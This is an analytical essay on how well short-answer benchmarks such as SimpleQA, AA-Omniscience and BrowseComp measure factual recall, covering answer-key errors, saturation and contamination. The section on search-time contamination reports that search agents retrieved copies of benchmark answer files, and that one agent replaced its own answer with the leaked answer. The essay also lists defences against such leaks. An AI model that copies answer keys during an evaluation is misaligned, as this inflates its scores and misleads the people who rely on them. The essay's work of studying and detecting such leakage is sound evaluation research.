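| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Fewer than 1 claim in 100 was wrong, but about 1 response in 17 contained a major error because each response makes many claims. The first two models rank in the same order on closed-book questions, with GPT-5 more than 12 points more accurate than GPT-5.1 on FACTS Parametric. Two models from one company are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the evidence from HalluHard that short-answer scores work best for comparing related models.

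GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate was 0.8% on this test, and its hallucination rate was 53.8% on HalluHard without search. Part of the gap arises because HalluHard also counts true claims with bad references as hallucinations. The choice of topics probably matters a great deal too. Fan and colleagues point out that, even without search, GPT-5 models get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, an older set of prompts for long answers about well-documented subjects. A long answer about a well-documented topic can therefore be far more reliable than a short one about an obscure topic.

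A test built from real prompts can still be unrepresentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of harmful requests that draw on conversations from actual use, but OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the resulting error rates do not reflect average traffic. A factuality test built from prompts that had caused mistakes would need the same warning.

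Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers failures that a short-answer test would not reveal. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the card, describes 1,000 prompts that ask the model to use a tool it doesn't have or work on a file that nobody attached. The model fails if it pretends to have the tool or file. Another test, MASK, pressures a model to see whether it will assert something it believes to be false. A model that knew every answer on SimpleQA could still fail this test. Mythos Preview stayed honest in 95.4% of cases and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in 90.3%.

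### The case for a narrow test

Defenders of SimpleQA can reply that it was never meant to predict accuracy in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues said they hoped to measure one dimension of factuality, and a test that isolates one ability is useful even if it predicts little else. SLAQ itself depends on such isolation. When a model gives the wrong birth year in a biography, only a separate question about the year can help show whether the model lacks the fact or failed to use it. A developer might fix the first problem with more training on rare facts and the second with training on longer tasks. HalluHard's long answers cannot separate these causes, and its judge is less reliable.

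The evidence supports using short-answer scores to study recall and, more tentatively, to compare models from the same family, but not to estimate error rates in ordinary use or to rank different companies' models. Averaging scores from several tests does not solve this problem, because models with similar averages can differ widely on the individual tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same overall FACTS score, at 62.1 and 61.8, but Gemini is 7 points ahead in recall and GPT-5 is 14 points ahead in search.

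## What happens when models can search or have seen the answers

A SimpleQA score measures recall only if the model cannot use a search engine and was not trained on the benchmark's answers. The questions are much easier for a model that can search or has already seen the answers.

### Why search makes the questions easy

Every reference answer in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric must be supported by a web page. This lets people check the answer key, but it also means that a model with search can look for a page that gives the answer. The questions are worded precisely to rule out other answers, which also makes searching easier because the wording usually contains the terms a search engine needs.

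Haas and colleagues report that models with tools achieve "near perfect performance" on SimpleQA Verified, but they give no figure. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested three search agents from the AI search company Perplexity on all 4,326 questions in the original SimpleQA. Their results imply that two of the agents, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro, answered roughly 93% correctly. The third, Sonar Deep Research, more than doubled its score when it could search.

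Sonar Pro scored 93% with search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 55% without it. A leaderboard that listed both scores in the same column would make Sonar Pro seem far more knowledgeable, when the main difference is that it could look things up.

The third trainer in OpenAI's audit matched 94.4% of the reference answers but researched the answers online, so the fair comparison is with models that can search. A person answering from memory would presumably get very few of these questions right.

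### Two ways for answers to leak

In training contamination, a benchmark's published questions and answers end up in the text a model is trained on. The model may then answer "Michio Sugeno" because that exact question was in its training data, even if it can answer nothing else about the Rosenblatt Award. In search-time contamination, an agent finds a copy of the answer file while working on a question. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that this can happen even when the benchmark is too new to have been in the model's training data.

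An agent answering a SimpleQA question might look up the fact in a list of award winners, which is a proper use of search, or copy it from the benchmark's answer file. The answer is the same either way, so determining which the agent did requires a record of the pages it retrieved.

### How often agents find the answer file

Han and colleagues ran the three Perplexity agents on SimpleQA and two harder tests, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, in May and June 2025. They logged every source the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

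| Benchmark | Answers for which the agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA | 1.9% to 4.2% |

In some logs, the agent openly chose the answer it had found over its own. Sonar Deep Research, for example, worked out a wrong answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam, compared it with the answer in the file, and switched to that.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 points higher on the affected questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. The affected questions might have been easier, so the researchers tested whether the copies helped by blocking Hugging Face and running the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%.

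The effect on total scores was small because few questions were affected. Sonar Pro retrieved a copy for 52 SimpleQA questions and answered all of them correctly. At its usual accuracy of 93%, it would have answered about 48 correctly, so the copies added roughly four correct answers out of 4,326 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 15-point gain on 3.4% of the questions would add about half a point to the total. That could matter in a close ranking, since OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points.

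These rates are specific to Perplexity's agents. Han and colleagues also tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those agents almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools could not read its dataset previews.

The detection method was also crude. It flagged only Hugging Face addresses that contained a name such as "simpleqa" or "hle", so it missed copies on other websites. The published code is case-sensitive and would miss an address spelled "SimpleQA", unless the researchers converted addresses to lower case first. It could also flag unrelated addresses, such as one containing the word "athlete", which includes "hle".

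Another experiment suggests that Hugging Face was not the only source of leaks. When the researchers limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam were lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages that copy or discuss the questions could explain the drop. But the filter may also have excluded ordinary later pages, and it relied on dates that some pages lack.

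### Looking beyond one website

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for leaks across the whole web. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions. A language model read what the agent retrieved and judged whether it gave away the answer. On one set, this judge found 83% of the leaks that human annotators found and raised no false alarms.

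The agent came across the answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, but only about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. Exam-preparation sites and forums had reposted many of the older questions, so checking Hugging Face addresses alone would have missed those leaks. The agent was about 97% accurate on the MedMCQA questions whose answers it came across.

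Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent's accuracy was 24.8% on all of these questions and 20.8% on those for which its search results showed no sign of a benchmark. This gap matches the reported 4%, but it is weak evidence of inflation because the second group may have been harder. On MedMCQA, the agent was more accurate on questions with no sign of a benchmark than it was overall. On Humanity's Last Exam, it found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to its score.

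### What each defence can detect

Benchmark builders and testers have several defences against leaks.

| Defence | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in the data file so that developers can filter it out of training data | Copies that keep the marker | Copies without it |
| Control access to the file | Direct downloads by people without permission | Copies that someone with permission posts elsewhere |
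| Block websites during the test | Copies on known sites | Copies in papers, blogs and forums |
| Search an agent's logs for the question's text | Copies on any site the agent opened | Reworded copies and training contamination |
| Remove questions that a search can answer | Questions that have become simple lookups | Answers that a model already learned in training |
| Keep the questions private | Most training and search-time leaks | Training on similar questions |
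| Compare public and private scores | Memorised public questions | Training on similar questions |

The first two defences failed for Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. Both were behind access controls on Hugging Face and carried markers, but people with access posted open copies, and some removed the markers. Han and colleagues asked for several of the copies to be taken down or restricted.

Humanity's Last Exam also removed searchable questions. A simple way to find candidates for removal is to run the same model with and without search and look for questions it gets right only with search. Removing them suits tests of reasoning but would leave SimpleQA with very few questions.

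Private questions are the strongest defence in the table, though they don't stay completely secret. A tester has to send them to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. The grader also receives the reference answers, and AA-Omniscience now uses an OpenAI model as its grader. Outsiders can't easily check what data these companies keep.

### Why matching scores are only partly reassuring

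A model trained on AA-Omniscience's public questions should score higher on them than on the private ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared public and private scores for 86 models on version 1.1. The correlation was 0.991, and the average public score was 0.2 points lower than the average private one. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation of the public questions.

A correlation of 0.991 is much weaker evidence about any single model, because individual scores still typically deviate from the trend line by 0.13 times their spread (√(1 − 0.991²)). If the models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be about 3 points. The original public set also had only 600 questions, so the margin of error for a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's results would be more than ±6 points, enough to hide a modest gain from memorisation.

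The comparison also can't detect training on similar questions. A developer could read the public questions, work out what sources they came from, and have a model write 100,000 more from the same court judgments and software manuals. Training on these would raise both public and private scores. *ConStat* (2024), a statistical method for detecting contamination, distinguishes gains limited to particular questions from gains like these, which extend across a benchmark but not to other tests of the same ability. Detecting the second kind requires another benchmark, such as one with different sources and a different style of question.

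A model trained on questions similar to the benchmark's learns real facts, so this training isn't necessarily cheating. But its score would then overstate how much it knows about subjects the benchmark doesn't cover.

### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on questions designed for searching. The best-known set is BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025. Its 1,266 questions are difficult because the right page is hard to find. The reference answers are short, and a language model grades the responses, as in SimpleQA.

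*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how OpenAI's trainers wrote the questions. A trainer started with the answer, such as a television series, and chose several facts that together should identify it. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s series whose stars included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Anyone who knows the series can check each clue in minutes, but finding it from the clues alone may require looking into dozens of casts.

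The trainers kept a question only if another person could not answer it within ten minutes. ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent also had to fail to answer it.

BrowseComp's main weakness is that a question written backwards from its answer may have other correct answers. The trainer can confirm that a series fits every clue, but can't check the cast of every other series from the decade. If a second series also fits, the grader will mark it wrong. Ambiguous SimpleQA questions have the same problem, but it is harder to detect in BrowseComp because few people will search long enough to find the other answer.

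BrowseComp also stores no source pages, which makes its answer key harder to audit than SimpleQA's. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the evidence. OpenAI's o3 searched for pages supporting each clue, and 14 university students spent more than 400 hours checking them. Of the 1,005 questions that reached the students, 830 passed. The most common reason for failure was that the students could not find enough evidence, so the answers to failed questions may still be correct. The check also did not prove that the answers to the questions that passed were unique.

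### Searching or remembering

A model can also answer some BrowseComp questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight model, answered 44.5% of questions correctly without tools in at least one of four attempts. The lowest score among the six models tested was 20.4%. A model may recognise the television series from the clues and search only to confirm it, so a high score doesn't necessarily reflect skill at finding unfamiliar information.

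The researchers then let the models search a fixed collection from which they had removed every page that supported the answer. MiniMax's score fell to 8.0%, well below its score without tools. They conclude that the models rely on search to confirm their guesses and make mistakes when they find no support. Another explanation is that a model is right to distrust an answer it can't find evidence for. A low score in this test therefore doesn't always mean that the model searched badly.

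Stronger evidence comes from 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new ones were probably not much harder to research.

### Current BrowseComp scores

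OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 91.5% for the model. The same table lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4%. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, which gives a margin of error of about ±1.5 points at this level, so the order of the three could be due to chance. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested Claude Opus 5 itself in August and measured 89.0%, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%.

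A BrowseComp score depends partly on the search engine. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents and changed only the software that searched it. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a system that matches documents by meaning. Using a fixed collection makes the test less like ordinary searching, but fairer, because agents can't find copies of the answers on the live web.

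Public rankings often combine results from different setups. In October 2026, Steel.dev, which collects published BrowseComp scores, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first with 92.2%, a score achieved by four copies of the model working in parallel. It ranked Claude Mythos 5 joint ninth with 88.0%, achieved by a single agent. A note beside that entry lists a score of 93.3% for Mythos 5 with several agents, which would have put it first.

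## How fast scores have risen and how benchmarks are renewed

In Wei and colleagues' original tests in October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score on SimpleQA, answering 42.7% of the questions correctly. A little over a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 71% correctly. Another rise of that size would take the best score to about 99%, which is higher than the answer key and the grader allow.

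### The highest score a model can reach

Because of errors in the key and the grader, a benchmark can be saturated well below 100%. Suppose a model knows every fact. Let π be the share of questions with faulty reference answers, m the chance that the model matches a faulty answer anyway, and f the share of matching answers that the grader wrongly rejects. The model's expected score is then:

ceiling = (1 − f) × (1 − π + πm)

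OpenAI's audit of SimpleQA suggests that π is about 3% and f is about 1.6%. If the model never matches a faulty answer, the ceiling is 95.4%. But some faulty questions have two defensible answers, and the model may give the one in the answer key. If it matches a quarter of the faulty answers, the ceiling is 96.2%. Search agents have scored about 93% on SimpleQA, so the true ceiling can't be much lower than 93%.

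As a model's score approaches the ceiling, its remaining failures become a weaker measure of the gaps in its knowledge. The table assumes a ceiling of 96% and a grader that never accepts a wrong answer.

| Reported accuracy | Accuracy with a perfect key and grader | Share of failures caused by the key or grader |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 45% | 3% |
| 72% | 75% | 11% |
| 90% | 94% | 38% |
| 94% | 98% | 65% |

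Small differences between models become hard to interpret even before scores approach 100%. Suppose two models score 93% and 94% on SimpleQA Verified, and on 40 of the 1,000 questions only one of the two is right. The margin of error for the difference is about ±1.2 points, so the ranking could be due to chance. A grader that unfairly marks down one model's phrasing could also create a gap that large. For practical purposes, a benchmark like SimpleQA is probably saturated once several leading models pass 90%.

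### The published scores

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haas and colleagues had measured 55.3% for the older model, so separate runs can differ by about a point. The table lists these results with others from earlier sections. Each row shows a leading model from one set of results, and models outside that set may have scored higher. Scores are comparable only within the same question set.

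| Question set | Date | Model | Accuracy | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | October 2024 | o1-preview | 42.7% | – | – |
| SimpleQA | 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | – | – |
| SimpleQA Verified | September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.6% | – |
| SimpleQA Verified | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | – | – |
| FACTS Parametric | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | – | – |
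| AA-Omniscience v1 | November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | – | – |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | – | 4.8 |
| AA-Omniscience v1 | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | – | 20 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | – | 46 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | – | 54 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 are the least certain, because the accuracy comes second-hand from the blog Live in the Future and the net score is calculated from the blog's numbers. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is also calculated.

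The error rate on SimpleQA Verified fell by 39% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind reports a 35% fall on FACTS Parametric. Because the two sets have different questions, the similar results suggest that the newer model recalls more facts in general, not just the ones SimpleQA tests. The results are weaker evidence about facts outside Wikipedia, because Wikipedia supports most of the answers in both sets.

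If the ceiling is 96%, Gemini 3 Pro closed about 42% of the gap that Gemini 2.5 Pro had left on SimpleQA Verified. Closing the same share of the remaining gap twice more would bring the best score to about 88%. SimpleQA Verified may have a somewhat higher ceiling than the original SimpleQA, because Haas and colleagues corrected many of the answers.

Scores can also stop being comparable over time when the questions stay the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs Haas and colleagues' benchmark itself and reports only accuracy. In August 2026, it began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. It chose this wording after testing nine instructions, and the question alone, on 12 models. Without an instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, which capped its accuracy at 18% however much it knew, while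 Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Across the models that Epoch tested again with the new instruction, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

Epoch retired all the scores it had measured without the instruction to guess. Its new scores are a better guide to what models have stored, but they no longer show whether a model would decline to answer if it weren't asked to guess. For a model that often declines, a jump between Epoch's old and new scores could come entirely from the change in prompt.

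### How Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000, called version 1.1. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Because the smaller set includes new questions, the company must have removed more than 2,400 of the 5,400 private ones.

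Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many models had to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly before it counted as saturated. It does publish a rule for CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. The hard subset leaves out the 30 problems that seven frontier models all solved in five out of five attempts. Even one failure in those 35 attempts keeps a problem in the subset. A looser rule for AA-Omniscience, such as removing any question that most models answer correctly, would also have discarded some questions that still distinguished between models.

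Removing solved questions spreads the scores out. If two models both answered every removed question correctly, and those questions made up a share s of the set, an accuracy of a becomes:

new accuracy = (a − s) / (1 − s)

Suppose Model A answers 80% of 6,000 questions correctly and Model B answers 77% correctly, and on 600 of the questions only one of the two is right. The tester then removes 2,000 questions that both answered correctly.

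| | All 6,000 questions | Remaining 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Model B | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| Gap | 3.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Margin of error for the gap | ±0.8 | ±1.2 |

The gap grows by half, but so does its margin of error. Discarding the removed questions makes the test cheaper to run and the gap easier to see on a chart. It doesn't make the gap more certain, because those questions contained no information about which model is better. To be more confident in the ranking, the tester has to add questions that only one of the models answers correctly. Artificial Analysis added questions but doesn't report how many.

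The old and new scores can't form one series. In the same calculation, Model A loses 10 points although its knowledge is unchanged, and Model B loses 11.5, so subtracting a fixed amount from every old score would not correct for the change. Artificial Analysis shows models' net scores on both versions side by side and warns that the lower scores reflect the new dataset, not worse models. Those pairs of scores could be used for a rough conversion between versions, but the conversion would be least reliable for new models that score higher than any in the comparison.

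The rise in the best accuracy from 57% to 68% therefore probably understates the improvement. If Claude Fable 5.1 could answer all the 2,400 or more discarded private questions, and did equally well on the old and new questions in version 1.1, its 68% would correspond to at least 82% on the original private set. This estimate is rough because some of the discarded questions may still have been hard for it.

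Pruning, like a difficulty filter, raises the share of faulty questions, which lowers the highest achievable score unless the builders correct the answer key. In the example, the share would rise from 3% to 4.5%. Artificial Analysis made corrections that should have offset some of this increase, but it gives no error rate for either version.

This benchmark's builders chose hard questions and have now removed many of those that models learned to answer, so the best net score of 54 can't show how reliably frontier models recall information in general. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless takes that score as a sign that they are far from reliable.

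### Knowing more or guessing less

A model can improve its net score by learning more facts or by abstaining more often when it doesn't know. With accuracy a and hallucination rate H written as fractions:

net score = 100 × (a − H(1 − a))

Claude 4.1 Opus led the launch results with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, with an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude would have scored about 38 with Gemini's accuracy and its own hallucination rate, or about 29 with Gemini's hallucination rate and its own accuracy. Greater caution therefore accounts for between 16 and 24 points of the 49-point difference, depending on which change is counted first. The true share is probably smaller, because Gemini achieved its accuracy on the harder version.

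Hallucination rates have fallen further than accuracy has risen. Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26% was one of the lowest at launch. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported a record low of 22% for xAI's Grok 4.20, which trailed the leaders by nine points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. By November, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 4% on version 1.1.

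The revision affects this series less than the others. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so removing questions that a model answered correctly leaves its rate unchanged. If Model A in the example had answered 15% of the original questions wrongly and abstained on 5%, its hallucination rate would be 75% before and after the removal, while its net score would fall from 65 to 47.5. Artificial Analysis' new and corrected questions could still have changed the rates somewhat.

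None of this requires a model to know more. For example, the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested raised penalised scores without changing the models' weights. Developers can train a model to abstain more often much as they train it to follow any other instruction, but teaching it thousands of obscure facts takes more data and perhaps a larger model.

Artificial Analysis now adds the two measures separately to its Intelligence Index, where they also favor different models. Accuracy is worth up to 10 points and a low hallucination rate up to 5. Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 of these 15 points and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4, although Claude answers more questions correctly. A model that abstained on every question would earn 5 points, so a rise in the index can come from caution alone. Accuracy is the more useful measure for readers interested in recall.

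### Whether recall saturates more slowly than reasoning

Progress on recall may well be slower, because a model can use a method of proof on many problems, while learning when Motavita was founded helps with only one question. The best-known comparison is with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the best score rose from 8.3% at launch in January 2025 to 48.4% in February 2026.

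The best accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 42.7% to about 71% over a similar period of 13 months. Because the two benchmarks' starting scores are so different, their gains are easier to compare in odds (the number of correct answers for each wrong one) than in percentage points. The odds rose about tenfold on Humanity's Last Exam and just over threefold on SimpleQA.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. Humanity's Last Exam had a stricter difficulty filter than SimpleQA, so its scores started low by design. It also tests a good deal of knowledge. Recall has sometimes improved quickly too. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, the odds of a correct answer doubled in five months. At that pace, they would rise nearly sevenfold in 13 months.

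Comparing one pair of models on several tests avoids some of these problems. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Search and 35% fewer on FACTS Parametric. At least for this pair, finding facts improved faster than remembering them. Results on CritPt v2 point in the same direction. At its launch, seven models could reliably solve 30 of its 70 research-level physics problems, but CritPt lets models run code while they work.

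HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, should now allow a better test of whether knowledge lags behind reasoning over time. It has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and Artificial Analysis reports the score on each half. The same models answer both halves under the same conditions with the same grader.

Model size could explain a lag, because a small model has less room to store separate facts. This would fit the link that Jackson and colleagues found between size and accuracy among open-weight models. It would also fit GPT-5 mini's results on the FACTS Leaderboard, where it ranks much lower in recall than in search.

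Small models have meanwhile caught up in other ways. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B (27 billion parameters) scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point behind both GLM-5.2 (753 billion) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). The index combines many abilities, so the score doesn't show how much Qwen can recall. If size limits recall more than reasoning, these three models should differ much more in AA-Omniscience accuracy than on the index.

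Scores depend on more than model size. On KoSimpleQA's Korean questions, Naver's HCX SEED 14B beat Llama 3.1 70B, a model five times its size, so training data evidently matters a great deal. The largest developers keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro improved because it was bigger, was trained on better data or learned more from the same data.

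### Asking easy questions repeatedly

Benchmark builders can also widen the gaps between models' scores again by changing what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 easy prompts. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related tasks, and the researchers test each model repeatedly.

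If a model has a chance q of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chances over k attempts are:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

success every time = qᵏ

| Chance of success on each attempt | At least one success in four | Success in all four |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97.4% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 98% | Over 99.99% | 92.2% |

The first measure barely distinguishes a model that fails 40% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, but the second separates them clearly. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may always fail one prompt and never fail another, but the published results follow the same pattern. Across 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scores ranged from 98.5% to 100% when one success was enough, and from 18.6% to 92.4% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related prompts.

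Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas also writes that the best model still gets about one in 13 easy questions wrong. But Astra's 92.4% score measures consistency over whole families of questions, and on single attempts the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

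Mistakes in the answer key lower scores more under the stricter rule. If 1% of the prompts had a wrong reference answer, about 4% of the families would contain at least one and would be almost impossible to pass. Occasional grading errors would add up in the same way over repeated attempts. These problems can't be severe here, given that one model scored 92.4%, but they would matter on a set with SimpleQA's estimated 3% error rate, where about 11% of families of four would contain a faulty question.

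Easy questions also go out of date. Kelly and colleagues wrote their seed prompts in May and June 2026 and gave five models four attempts at each, keeping a prompt only if at least one attempt failed. If every model failed a prompt 5% of the time, there would be about a 64% chance of at least one failure in the 20 attempts, so this filter is good at finding occasional lapses. By November, frontier models had made "significant progress", according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The company gave the public until 15 December to submit everyday questions that current models still got wrong. Such a contest provides a steady supply of new questions, but it selects ones that models appear to get wrong, so someone has to check that the contestants' answers are right.

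Humanity's First Exam gives a model a point only if it answers correctly four times in a row. The exam doesn't test recall, and 73% of the wrong answers came from tasks that depend on interpreting images, but the same rule could work for obscure facts. A model that produces a fact 60% of the time would earn the point 60% of the time on a single attempt, but only about 13% of the time under this rule. A short-answer benchmark near saturation could use the rule to separate facts that a model reliably recalls from those it sometimes gets right, without new questions.
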